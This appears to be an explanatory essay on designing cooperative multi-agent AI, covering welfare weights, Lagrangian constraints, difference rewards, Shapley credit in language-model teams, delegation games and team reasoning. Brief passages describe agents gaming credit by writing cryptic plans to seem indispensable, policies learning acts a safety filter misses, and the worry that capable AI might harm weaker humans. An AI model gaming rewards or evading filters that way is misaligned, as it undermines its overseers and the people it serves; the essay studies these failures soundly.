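The reciprocal cooperator earns more only by exploiting unconditional cooperators, whose payoff falls from 3 to 0. A designer would choose it to win a tournament, but would accept the lower score to get an agent that values cooperation.

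The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conditional strategies as more convincing as designs for agents than as moves within a game. A person can announce an intention to cooperate and then ignore it, but a program has to follow its code. This answers MacIntosh's worry about revoking the disposition, although the program cooperates only because of what he would call a mechanism. The approach is also easier to apply to a short program than to a trained neural network, whose behavior can't be read directly from its weights.

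### Partners with nothing to offer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions both the logic of Gauthier's argument and the morality that follows from it. Suppose an eccentric offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" It is rational to press the button, but it hardly seems rational to tear out your hair when your roommate finishes a jigsaw puzzle and shouts the word. A disposition can be worth acquiring even if the acts it leads to are foolish.

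Gauthier's agents also follow terms they would have agreed to in a negotiation that never took place. Carlsmith points out that for almost any strange commitment, we can imagine a situation in which making it would have been beneficial. Gauthier therefore has to explain why his imaginary negotiation binds people when these other imaginary situations do not. A designer similarly has to decide which imaginary negotiation agents should follow, since agents that imagine different ones may each act fairly by their own standards and still fail to cooperate.

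Carlsmith's most serious objection is that Gauthier's argument can fail to protect the weak. Suppose two men, Big and Little, can each create either one happy day for himself or two for the other. If both give, each gets two. But Big can instead get three by burning Little alive. A self-interested Big does better by burning Little than by cooperating, so Gauthier's argument gives him no reason for restraint. The less Little can contribute, the smaller the gain for which Big would burn him.

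Carlsmith warns against assuming that rationality alone will make very capable AI systems cooperative, since their relation to humans might be like Big's to Little. A welfare weight avoids this problem because it makes Big count Little's losses even if Little has nothing to offer. But a preference for cooperating might not protect Little if it covers only partners with similar preferences, as MacIntosh's does.

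### Constraints in machine learning

Engineers can train an agent to maximize its own payoff subject to a constraint, and a common method turns the constraint into a price. Suppose an agent's partner must get at least 3 on average. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the agent the objective

L = r_i + λ(r_j − 3)

where r_i and r_j are the two material payoffs and λ, the multiplier, is never negative. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise L and adjusting λ. If the partner got less than 3, λ rises, and if it got more, λ falls.

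At any moment, λ acts as a welfare weight, because subtracting 3λ from every outcome does not change which is best. In the running game, the agent needs a λ of at least 1/3 to cooperate, the same as the reciprocating agent. If exploiting a cooperator gave the agent 6 instead of 4, the agent would give up 3 by cooperating, as much as its partner gains, so it would need a λ of at least 1. An agent with a fixed λ of 1/2 would therefore cooperate in the running game but defect in the modified one.

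Under the constraint, the agent learns to cooperate in both. Suppose each update changes λ by 0.05 for each unit of difference between the partner's payoff and the target. While the agent defects against a cooperator, the partner gets 0 and λ rises by 0.15 per update. λ passes 1/3 after three updates and 1 after seven.

A welfare weight limits how much the agent will give up for each unit its partner gains, whereas a constraint guarantees the partner's payoff however much the agent must give up. If exploiting a cooperator gave the agent 300, the constrained agent would still cooperate, giving up 297 so that its partner could gain 3. An unreachable target is worse. If the partner could never get more than 2, λ would keep rising until the agent cared about almost nothing except its partner's payoff, so a designer should cap λ.

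Two agents with this constraint can escape mutual defection. While both defect, each gets 1, so each λ rises by 0.1 per update, and after four updates both agents cooperate. A bonus given only for mutual cooperation, however, leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium. But the constraint also protects partners that never cooperate. To give a permanent defector an average of 3, the agent has to cooperate two-thirds of the time, so its own average payoff is only 1/3.

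Gauthier's agent cooperates only with cooperators, so a constraint that protects the partner only when the partner cooperates would be a closer match. This prevents a permanent defector from exploiting the agent. However, two agents that always defect never violate the constraint, so λ stays at 0 and they never learn to cooperate.

MacIntosh's distinction applies here too. A multiplier puts the constraint into the agent's objective, so the agent is trained to prefer acts that satisfy it. A filter is a mechanism that blocks forbidden acts after the policy has chosen them, and the policy may learn to choose acts that the filter misses. Designers can use both, with the multiplier shaping what the agent learns and the filter catching mistakes.

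Constrained learning with several agents has worked best in teams that share a reward. In 2023, Shangding Gu and colleagues reported methods, including one based on Lagrange multipliers, that trained simulated robots to stay within safety limits while performing about as well as robots trained without those limits. No agent in such a team gains by defecting, and the limits concern physical safety, which is easier to measure than what another agent receives. In a social dilemma, the partner's payoff also depends on what the partner is learning, so a multiplier λ that was once high enough may become too low. The multiplier has to keep adjusting after deployment, because freezing it would give the agent a fixed welfare weight again.

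## Scoring the interaction as a whole

A welfare weight, bonus or constraint belongs to one agent. A designer can instead write one joint objective for what all the agents do together. This is a function G that assigns one number to the whole history of an interaction, including every state, message and act in order.

Economists more often describe an interaction by each agent's payoff, and combine the payoffs using a welfare function, such as their sum. A welfare function is one kind of joint objective, but it gives two histories the same score whenever every agent's payoff is the same in both. Other joint objectives can score such histories differently, for instance by giving a lower score to one in which an agent threatened another.

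### One reward for the whole team

The simplest way to use a joint objective is to give every agent the same reward, G. If G is the sum of payoffs in the running game, each agent receives 6 when both cooperate, 4 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating adds 2 to G whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The agents make the same choices as they would with a welfare weight of 1/2.

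A shared reward is hard to learn from because, as Du and colleagues explain, agents cannot tell from a single number whose action produced it. Suppose each of 101 agents adds 2 to the total by cooperating, and each currently cooperates half the time. The other 100 agents' choices give the total a standard deviation of 10, five times the effect of an agent's own choice. An agent would have to try cooperating and not cooperating about 200 times each before the difference in average reward was twice its standard error. With one partner, two tries of each would be enough.

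The difference reward removes much of this noise. If z is what all the agents do, agent i receives

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z with i's act replaced by a default act)

Tumer and Wolpert explain in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this keeps the agent aligned with G because the subtracted term depends only on what the others do. When the agent changes its act, D_i and G therefore change by the same amount. In the running game with defection as the default, cooperating earns 6 − 4 = 2 with a cooperator and 4 − 2 = 2 with a defector, while defecting always earns 0. The agent among 100 others also gets 2 or 0, so it can learn from one try of each act. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this reward "wonderful life utility" because the subtracted term resembles the value of G in a world where the agent had never existed.

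Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on a problem in which each agent decides whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the goal is for the errors of the chosen devices to cancel out. With 100 agents, those that received the shared reward had difficulty learning. The best results came from a variant that subtracts the average of G over the agent's possible acts. With 1,000 agents, its remaining error was up to 20 times smaller than that of a simple search.

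A difference reward preserves G's ranking only when a single agent changes its act. Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that difference rewards have the same pure-strategy equilibria as the shared reward. Agents can therefore still get stuck in a poor equilibrium that two of them would have to leave together. In the Hi-Lo game, for example, two players want to match on the better of two options but may match on the worse.

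The alignment can also fail when others respond to what the agent does. Suppose one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. With a clear plan, the team scores 10, and the second agent's work would be worth 7 without the plan. With a cryptic plan, the second agent spends its time decoding, so the team scores 6, and that work would be worth 0 without the plan. If the designer computes the planner's reward by deleting the plan from the record, changing nothing else, and subtracting the resulting score from the team's, the planner earns 3 for the clear plan and 6 for the cryptic one. It learns to make itself indispensable even though this lowers the team's score. Letting the second agent act again without the plan prevents this, because the subtracted score is then the same in both cases.

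Difference rewards also needn't add up to the team's score. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, three agents produce a team score of 14, but their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15, because agents that make each other more productive each get credit for the same gain. The Shapley value instead averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. In the example, it gives the agents about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. Calculating it requires a score for every possible subgroup, so engineers usually estimate it from a sample of orders.

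### Credit in teams of language models

In a team of language models, an act is usually a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to try them all. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 84 works as of May 2026, including benchmarks and industrial systems. Of these, 23 assigned reward or credit to a whole agent, and two assigned it to individual messages. Only one estimated what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message.

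That method is C3, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trace Is the State*. It returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, replaces the message with another that the agent might have written, and lets the rest of the team finish the task again. The credit for a message is the average final reward it leads to, minus the average for the alternatives. With four reruns per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns, compared with 0.29 for a learned model that predicted each message's value. A team of two agents trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on a set of mathematics problems than a team trained with the better of two rival methods.

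A rerun is accurate only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next. Agents that exchange text inside one program can meet this condition, but a team that has already sent an email or moved money can't return to the state before it did so.

Removing the agent takes less computation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's results with and without the agent, partly because a shared reward can encourage agents to free-ride. The method often helped pairs of agents on mathematics problems, but its gains varied across models and datasets. Chen and colleagues show that removing an agent also changes what later agents read. This shifts the credit for all of the agent's possible messages by the same amount, so the messages are still ranked correctly, but comparisons between agents can be misleading.

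*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids rerunning the task by fitting a simple model of how much each agent's action adds to the reward, then sampling how later agents would have responded to a different action. On a coding task, the team missed 61 percent less reward during training with this method than with a shared reward.

An experiment in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of credit most clearly. Four small language models searched a collection of documents for pairs of statements that contradict each other. The team's score, F1, combines precision (the share of reported pairs that are real contradictions) and recall (the share of real contradictions that the team reports). The table shows the results after 40 training steps.

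| Training reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.3% | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Shared team reward | 15.3% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| Based on the Shapley value | 58.4% | 9.2% | 15.9% |

With the shared reward, the agents reported many more pairs, and most of them were wrong. The reward based on the Shapley value penalizes each agent for its own false reports and splits the credit for a real contradiction among the agents that found it. The F1 score also encouraged guessing. He and colleagues prove that another report raises the expected F1 whenever its probability of being right is more than half the current F1, a threshold of only about 5 percent for the untrained team.

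All these teams worked on a task whose result a program could check, and none faced a social dilemma. The teams were also small, with at most eight agents in the experiments with trained language models above. By comparison, the Chinese company Moonshot reports that its Kimi K2.6 system can coordinate up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps.

### Choosing what to measure

Better credit helps agents pursue G, whatever G is. Choosing it is partly an ethical decision. Suppose two agents could end up with payoffs of 10 and 1, or with 5 each:

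| Joint objective | (10, 1) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 10 |
| Product | 10 | 25 |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 |

The sum is higher for (10, 1), while the product and the minimum are higher for (5, 5). Someone who chooses the sum accepts that one agent may lose 4 so that another can gain 5.

This choice also affects whether agents cooperate at all. With the sum as a shared reward, cooperation is dominant in the running game. With the minimum, the agents receive 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does and 1 if neither does, which makes this an assurance game. An agent then cooperates if it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability above 1/4. With the product, the corresponding rewards are 9, 0 and 1, and the threshold falls to 1/10.

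The sum and the minimum depend on units, as welfare weights do. If the second agent's payoff is measured in cents instead of dollars, the two outcomes become (10, 100) and (5, 500). The sum is now higher for the equal outcome and the minimum is higher for the unequal one, so both rankings reverse. The product is still higher for the equal outcome, because the change multiplies both products by 100.

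John Nash proposed solving bargaining problems by maximising the product of the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* lists four conditions that only this solution satisfies. No agent could do better without another doing worse, agents in symmetrical positions gain equally, changes of scale do not affect the outcome, and neither does removing options that would not have been chosen. The ranking of outcomes can depend on what the agents would get without an agreement. If each would get −20, the products are 30 × 21 = 630 for (10, 1) and 25 × 25 = 625 for (5, 5), so the unequal outcome now ranks higher.

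When outcomes depend on chance, the designer also has to choose whether to apply the minimum to expected payoffs or to the payoffs the agents actually receive. A coin toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10) gives each agent an expected payoff of 5.5, so under the first rule it scores higher than an equal split of (5, 5). Under the second rule, the toss scores 1 and the equal split scores 5.

### What outcomes leave out

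A welfare function depends only on the agents' payoffs, so it can't measure whether they cooperated. For example, two agents could each collect 100 apples in three different runs of Cleanup. In the first, they take turns cleaning the river. In the second, one agent threatens to fire its beam unless the other cleans. In the third, the designer's program happens to keep the river clean and the agents never interact. The payoffs are identical, so cooperation, coercion and luck all get the same score, whether the welfare function is the sum, the product or the minimum.

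Moore gave a reason to think the runs could differ in value. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that some wholes are organic unities, whose value is not the sum of the values of their parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does mere consciousness, but that someone's consciousness of a beautiful object has great value. Two agents' cleaning and two piles of apples might likewise be worth more as parts of a shared arrangement than separately.

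If the score of an outcome in the running game is the value of one agent's act plus the value of the other's, the scores for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to the same amount as the scores for the two mixed outcomes. The total payoff meets this condition, because 6 + 2 = 4 + 4. If the designer adds 1 when both cooperate, the sums are 9 and 8, so no values for the separate acts can reproduce the score. This affects training too, because the basic version of COSAC assumes that each agent's contribution can be added up separately. Deshmukh and colleagues have to include extra terms for pairs of agents to capture effects like the bonus for mutual cooperation.

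Many people will reject a score of this kind because it can rank one history above another that is better for everyone, just as agents that value joint work may work together when they would do better alone. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that, under mild assumptions, any standard that gives weight to something other than individual welfare will sometimes rank one outcome above another that everyone prefers.

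A designer could avoid this by using cooperation only to break ties between histories with equal welfare. But then the agents would never give up welfare for cooperation, and valuing it would rarely affect what they do. A designer who wants cooperation to matter more has to accept some loss of welfare, and should decide in advance how much. Some of the apparent loss may be a measurement error, since a coerced partner may leave or retaliate after the designer has stopped measuring welfare.

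### Specifying the process

A designer can also state directly what the agents should do, or be able to do, together. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for such statements. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true if the agents in group C have a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever everyone else does (Patil, 2022, *Modelling Control Arguments via Cooperation Logic in Unforeseen Scenarios*). In the running game, one agent alone can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting, but not 3. The two agents together can guarantee that both get 3.

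In Cleanup, a designer could use ATL to require that an agent that cleans the river could have refused safely:

⟨⟨agent 2⟩⟩ (agent 2 does not clean and nobody fires at it)

This condition would exclude the run with the threat. It is strict because an agent within range of any beam cannot guarantee its own safety, even if nobody intends to fire. A rule that nobody may fire at an agent for refusing to clean would be easier to satisfy, but somebody would have to judge why an agent fired.

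ATL describes what agents can do but leaves out what they have reason to do. Rational synthesis, which Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman and Yoad Lustig introduced in 2010, adds the agents' own objectives. In the cooperative version, an algorithm looks for strategies, one for each agent, that together meet the specification and leave no agent able to gain by deviating alone. If the specification is "both agents always cooperate", no solution exists for a single round of the running game with material payoffs. If the game repeats and each agent values the next round at least a third as much as the present one, grim trigger is a solution. The cooperative version assumes that agents will follow the strategies the algorithm suggests. A stricter version requires a system that meets the specification however the other agents respond, provided they reach an equilibrium. This is much harder because always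 defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

Another approach changes what counts as a solution to the game. *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games* (Letchford, Conitzer and Jain, 2008) considers games in which two players take turns and see every move. Reasoning backwards from the last move predicts defection in the running game, as it does for Hume's two farmers. The paper's solution concept instead models players who trust each other when both can benefit, and who do not violate that trust. If the first player cooperates, the second should too, and both get 3. The standard applies to the two moves together, since the second player's defection is a betrayal only because the first player took a risk.

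These methods need a precise account of what the agents did, which is often missing for language models. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) notes that older multi-agent systems used message formats that distinguished between kinds of message, such as requests and promises. Language models mostly use ordinary language and keep no explicit record of their commitments. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor, and their assistant asks the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The host's assistant might ask the visitor and mention who wants to know. A formal protocol could distinguish "tell me if you know" from "find out for me". A designer could require language models to use such a protocol for promises and agreements and let them write freely otherwise.

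### Agents that act for different people

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), study agents that each act for a different person, called a principal. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the motorway and a beach road. The table shows the payoffs to the cars, and then to their passengers:

| First car, second car | Cars | Passengers |
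|---|---|---|
| Motorway, motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Motorway, beach | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach, motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beach, beach | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Taking the motorway is the dominant strategy for both cars, so they both take it and cause congestion, and the passengers get 2 and 3. If the cars cooperated to maximize their own total, they would take different roads. But they would have no reason to prefer the arrangement that gives the passengers 4 and 6 to the one that gives them 3 each. If each car pursued its passenger's payoff, both arrangements would be equilibria. The passengers therefore need their cars to act for them and to cooperate.

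Sourbut and colleagues measure these two requirements separately, and divide each into alignment and capability:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close the agent comes to its best response |
| Cooperation | How similar the agents' preferences are to their joint welfare | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best possible welfare they close |

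Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are. To calculate it, every utility function is shifted and rescaled to a standard size, and the distance between them is measured. With the scaling used in the paper's experiments, two selfish agents in the running game have a collective alignment of about 0.11 out of 1. It rises to about 0.38 at a welfare weight of 0.3 and to 1 at a weight of 1/2. Cooperation becomes dominant at a weight of 1/4, well before the agents' preferences are close.

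Their main theorem limits how far the principals' average welfare can fall below its maximum. The limit is a sum of terms for how poorly agents match their principals, how far they fall short as individuals, and how much of the possible gain from cooperation they miss. Another term depends on whether all the agents express their principals' payoffs on the same scale, which can matter even when the agents are perfect in every other respect. For example, if two agents maximize the sum of their own payoffs, but the first counts in dollars and the second in cents, they will choose (5, 5) over (10, 1), although the principals' total is lower. Even then, no alternative would be a Pareto improvement for the principals.

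Sourbut and colleagues also prove that even under perfect control, where each agent does exactly what its principal wants, the only equilibrium can be one in which the principals lose almost all the welfare they could have had. The same can happen when the agents' preferences are almost identical, as in the Traveler's Dilemma. In their simulations with randomly generated games, raising each measure improved the principals' welfare, and alignment mattered more than capability in the small games they highlight.

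The measures are harder to apply to real agents. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate from observed payoffs, but capability is not, because an observer who only sees agents working together can't tell how well each would do alone. In the running game, cooperating is an agent's worst response in terms of material payoff. An observer who took that payoff to be the agent's utility would therefore rate a cooperating agent's individual capability at 0, even if the agent was doing what its designer intended.

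### Observers, owners and training signals

Scoring a joint objective requires someone who can see the whole interaction. A company that runs all the agents on its own platform can keep a complete record, but when agents meet on the open internet, different companies usually hold parts of the record. A platform could check only a random tenth of interactions and multiply the penalties by ten, which leaves the expected penalty unchanged if the agent's owner can pay the larger amount. Sampling doesn't help when the important acts leave no record, such as a threat made through another channel.

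Agents with different owners are a more serious difficulty, because an owner may do better by leaving. In game theory, a division of the gains is in the core if no group of agents could do better on its own. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each have a left glove, a third has the only right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The Shapley value gives the agents 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. But the agent with the right glove and one of the others receive only 5/6 between them, so they could leave and share 1. Sometimes no division is in the core. If any two of three agents can earn 1 together and the third adds nothing, at least one pair always receives less than 1.

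Owners may not have to accept a common score if payments can align their interests with it. A platform could let each agent keep its material payoff but charge it for any amount its partner loses because it didn't cooperate. In the running game, defecting lowers the partner's payoff by 3, so a defector pays 3. After the charge, a defector gets 1 against a cooperator and −2 against another defector, while a cooperator gets 3 and 0. Cooperation is therefore dominant, and nobody pays when both cooperate. This calculation is a difference reward with cooperation as the default. If defection were the default, the platform would pay each cooperator 3, and the incentives would be the same.

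An owner who joins such a platform may still see cooperation only as a way to avoid the charge, and can switch to a defecting agent after leaving. If the designer trains the agents on the charge itself, they may learn to avoid imposing losses on partners even where nobody collects the charge. Whether they do depends on what they learn to value from their individual signals. Difference rewards and Shapley values measure how an agent's act changed the score, but the agent could come to value the score, its own contribution, or only the acts that earned credit in training. As with the warm glow in Cleanup, the agent's choice when another agent could do the job depends on which of these it values.

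## Team reasoning and shared intention

Agents that share a reward want the same result, but they can still fail to reach it. The Hi-Lo game shows this in its simplest form. Two players each pick High or Low without communicating, and always receive the same payoff:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Why shared payoffs are not enough

When two players each get 2 if both pick High, 1 if both pick Low and 0 if they pick differently, High seems the obvious choice. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report that virtually all experimental subjects pick it. Standard game theory has trouble explaining why. A player that expects its partner to pick High with probability q gets 2q on average from High and 1 − q from Low, so it should pick High only if q is above 1/3. But its partner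 faces the same problem, so what each should expect depends on what the other expects. Both picking Low is also an equilibrium, because a player that switches alone falls from 1 to 0. Two agents that learn by gradient ascent and start by picking High 20 percent of the time will end up always picking Low.

Caring about the partner doesn't help, because both players get the same payoff in every cell. Any weighted average of the two payoffs therefore leaves the table unchanged. Guilt and envy never arise, and a team reward equal to the sum of the payoffs only doubles each number.

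A player with no information might assume that its partner is equally likely to pick either option. High is then worth 1 and Low 0.5. Gold and Colman call this argument fallacious, because a partner who reasons in the same way will pick High for certain, which contradicts the assumption. The assumption still leads both agents to High, so a designer might accept the contradiction. But it fails in a riskier game that Gold and Colman take from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In that game, mutual cooperation gives each player 9 and mutual defection 7, while a lone defector gets 8 and a lone cooperator 0. At even odds, cooperating is worth 4.5 and defecting 7.5, so both players defect.

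The same problem arises when guilt, reciprocity or a bonus for mutual cooperation turns the running example into an assurance game, because the agents don't know which equilibrium to expect.

### Asking what we should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve such games by team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", looks for the combination of acts that is best for the group, and then does their part. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to pick High, so a team reasoner picks High.

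Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, explains that team reasoning works if it is common knowledge that every member reasons as part of the group and uses the same standard, and if one combination of actions is uniquely best. In the running game, if the standard is the sum of the payoffs, mutual cooperation scores 6, mutual defection scores 2, and the outcome where only one player cooperates scores 4, so two team reasoners cooperate. Each would get a higher material payoff by defecting, but neither is choosing a best reply to the other.

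The theory does not specify which standard to use. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that a designer can choose a team payoff that justifies any Pareto-optimal combination of acts. In the running game, that includes one agent cooperating while the other exploits it, so the designer has to choose the standard as carefully as any other joint objective.

Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how people come to reason as a team. Bacharach thinks it depends on how they frame the situation. Games in which everyone could do better together tend to make players think as "we", but a player who notices that its partner could double-cross it may keep reasoning as an individual. Sugden thinks people choose to reason as a team when each of them would get more than they could guarantee alone, which is a payoff of 1 in the running example. In his later work, a convention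 only has to be mutually beneficial, so a convention of picking Low can count as a solution to Hi-Lo. A designer who wants the best result would need the stricter version of team reasoning.

Neither thinks that a player can decide whether to reason as a team by asking which way of reasoning best serves its goals, because that requires first specifying whether the goals are the individual's or the group's. Gold and Colman doubt that rationality alone can settle whose goals to use, and suggest that the case for identifying with a group rests on morality. An AI agent's designer can settle it by building the agent to reason as a member of a particular group.

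### Doubt about the partner

Bacharach also considered what a team reasoner should do when others may not reason in the same way. Suppose each player is a team reasoner with probability ω and otherwise defects. The team reasoner looks for the plan that gives the group the highest expected score, allowing for members who don't follow it. If the plan is to cooperate, the expected score in the running game is

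ω²·u_C + 2ω(1 − ω)·u_F + (1 − ω)²·u_D

where u_C, u_F and u_D are the scores when both players cooperate, when only one does and when neither does. The table compares two standards, the sum of the payoffs and the smaller payoff:

| Plan | Sum | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, ω = 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Cooperate, ω = 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate, ω = 0.75 | 5 | 1.75 |
| Cooperate, ω = 1 | 6 | 3 |
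| Defect, any ω | 2 | 1 |

If the team's objective is the sum of the payoffs, cooperating is the better plan whenever ω is above 0, but if it is the smaller payoff, cooperating is better only when ω is above 1/2. An agent that received the smaller payoff as its reward but reasoned individually would be less cautious and cooperate whenever ω is above 1/4, because if it defects, its partner may still cooperate, which leaves one of them with 0. A plan for both to defect removes this risk.

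Gold and Colman point out that a team reasoner that adds up payoffs may cooperate even with a partner it knows will defect. In the running game, cooperating with a defector produces a total of 4 instead of 2, but leaves the cooperator with 0. Bacharach accepted this because a team reasoner cares about the team's payoff. Sugden disagreed, holding that players should reason as a team only if they are assured that the others will too, which Gold and Colman interpret as requiring ω = 1. This condition protects the agent but rules out cooperation with almost any stranger. A compromise would be to cooperate when ω is above 1/3, since a cooperator's own expected payoff, 3ω, is then higher than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

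An agent could estimate ω from its partner's behaviour. *Theory of Minds* (2019) presents a model that infers from three hunters' movements which of them are working together. Its estimates matched people's judgments well across nine scenarios, and it often identified a team after a single move, before anyone had caught anything. But the method would be less reliable with a partner that pretends to be on the team until it can gain by leaving.

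### Evidence of team reasoning

An experimenter who wants to separate team reasoning from altruism needs a game in which the two lead to different choices. Hi-Lo is one, because altruism gives players no reason to favour High. The game with "keep" and "give" is another, because two pure altruists both give, while two team reasoners both keep.

In *Cooperation in Subset Team Games*, Peterson (2018) cites experiments by Colman and colleagues in which people often chose what was best for the group rather than for themselves. A large weight on others' welfare can lead to the same choices, so the near-universal choice of High in Hi-Lo is clearer evidence that altruism is not the whole explanation. It does not prove team reasoning, because several other theories that Gold and Colman discuss also predict High. Players might expect others to choose as they do, assume that a less thoughtful partner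 picks at random, or imagine what the two would agree to if they could talk.

The same ambiguity affects experiments on language models. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of each of 13 models play single-round games without communicating. They told each model that the other players ran the same model and, in the two-player games, asked it to maximize its own reward. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma.

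The smaller open-weight models had the most trouble when the players needed to choose different actions. Several scored below −0.5 because two copies tended to make the same choice. A team reasoner could have trouble here too. If one agent should clean while the other picks apples, and it doesn't matter which does which, an agent trying to do its part in the best combination still doesn't know which part is its own.

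Larger groups were also harder. In games with four to six agents, Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the open-weight models, and most did worse than the equilibrium benchmark when the two teams had to divide themselves between actions in the same way. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best, scored 0.13 with two actions but −0.12 with three.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the successes to the models' knowledge that their partners reason identically. A model could use this knowledge without team reasoning, by treating its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could pair the model with a different one and tell each that the other is looking for the best joint plan. A model that relies on similarity would then have less reason to cooperate, while a team reasoner would have just as much.

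### Intending to act together

Team reasoning explains how agents pick a joint plan but not how they should carry it out. The philosopher Michael Bratman addressed this in an account of what he called shared cooperative activity, which has three main features:

- Mutual responsiveness: each participant adjusts to what the other intends and does, knowing that the other is doing the same.
- Commitment to the joint activity: each intends that they do it together, though perhaps for different reasons.
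- Commitment to mutual support: each is ready to help the other play their part.

The participants' detailed plans must also fit together. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one intends to paint it all red and the other all blue, their plans conflict. Coercion also rules out shared cooperative activity, so an agent that cleans the river under threat is not engaged in it.

In one of Bratman's examples, two singers perform a duet and follow each other closely, but neither would help if the other faltered. If neither falters, the performance sounds the same as one by singers who would have helped, so a payoff calculated from the performance would be the same for both pairs. A designer who wants mutual support therefore has to create training situations where a partner needs help and check whether the agent provides it.

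Bratman's account does not solve Hi-Lo by itself. Two agents might each intend that they both pick High, but only if the other intends it too, so each agent's choice would still depend on the other's. The account also does not specify why the agents want to act together, so two selfish agents could meet all three conditions because each expects to benefit.

Computer scientists turned similar ideas into rules for artificial agents. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions, in which a team forms a joint persistent goal. The members mutually believe they have not yet achieved the goal, and none may drop it until they mutually believe it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member that privately discovers one of these things typically has to tell the others.

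Suppose two agents are cleaning the river in Cleanup and one learns that a leak upstream makes the work pointless. A selfish agent might leave without telling its partner and reach the apples first. An agent with a shared reward would tell its partner if it calculated that this would raise the total reward. An agent with a joint intention tells its partner without making that calculation, so the partner can treat silence as a sign that the work is still worth doing.

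Mutual belief is a hard condition to meet. If messages can get lost, the agent that sends the last confirmation never knows whether it arrived, so no number of confirmations is enough to establish mutual belief. A practical system has to let an agent leave after making a reasonable effort to inform the others.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans describes the plan itself in more detail. The group needs a recipe for the task, or a way of finding one, and each step needs an agent or subgroup that is able to do it and intends to. The members also intend that the others succeed, which gives them reason to help and to avoid interfering with one another. The plan can be incomplete at first, and the agents fill in the details as they work. By assigning the steps, a SharedPlan settles which combination of actions to choose when two are equally good, which team reasoning alone cannot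 do. Language-model agents could write down such a plan and who has accepted each step, which would also give them an explicit record of their commitments, something they usually lack.

### Promoting cooperation cooperatively

The value of acting together may also lie in how people pursue it. In *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people and rational AI systems should take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, rather than direct their actions at final goals. In these practices, doing something well tends to create the conditions for doing it well again. The mathematician Terence Tao similarly observed that good mathematical work of one kind tends to lead to good work of other kinds. Grietzer therefore considers it artificial to ask whether a good proof is a means or an end.

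People who value a practice promote it in ways that are true to the practice, or as Grietzer puts it, they "promote x x-ingly". Scientists who care about the truth spread it by publishing research, not by bribing or threatening those who disagree. Grietzer treats virtues such as kindness and honesty as practices that apply to everything an agent does. An agent that valued cooperation in this way would build it by making fair offers and keeping its promises. It would not blackmail others into cooperating, even if that produced more cooperation.

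Grietzer gives this idea a mathematical form, which for cooperation would be

U(a) = f(c(a)) + g(C(a))

where c(a) is how cooperative act a is, and C(a) is the expected total cooperativeness of the agent's later acts if it does a. Both functions have an upper limit, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f can reach 10 and g can reach 4:

| Act | Present (f) | Future (g) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
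| Help the partner now | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Help a little less, and spend the time drafting a lasting agreement | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Trick the partner into a lasting agreement | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The agent accepts a small loss of cooperativeness now for a large gain later, but it refuses the trick no matter how much future cooperation that would bring.

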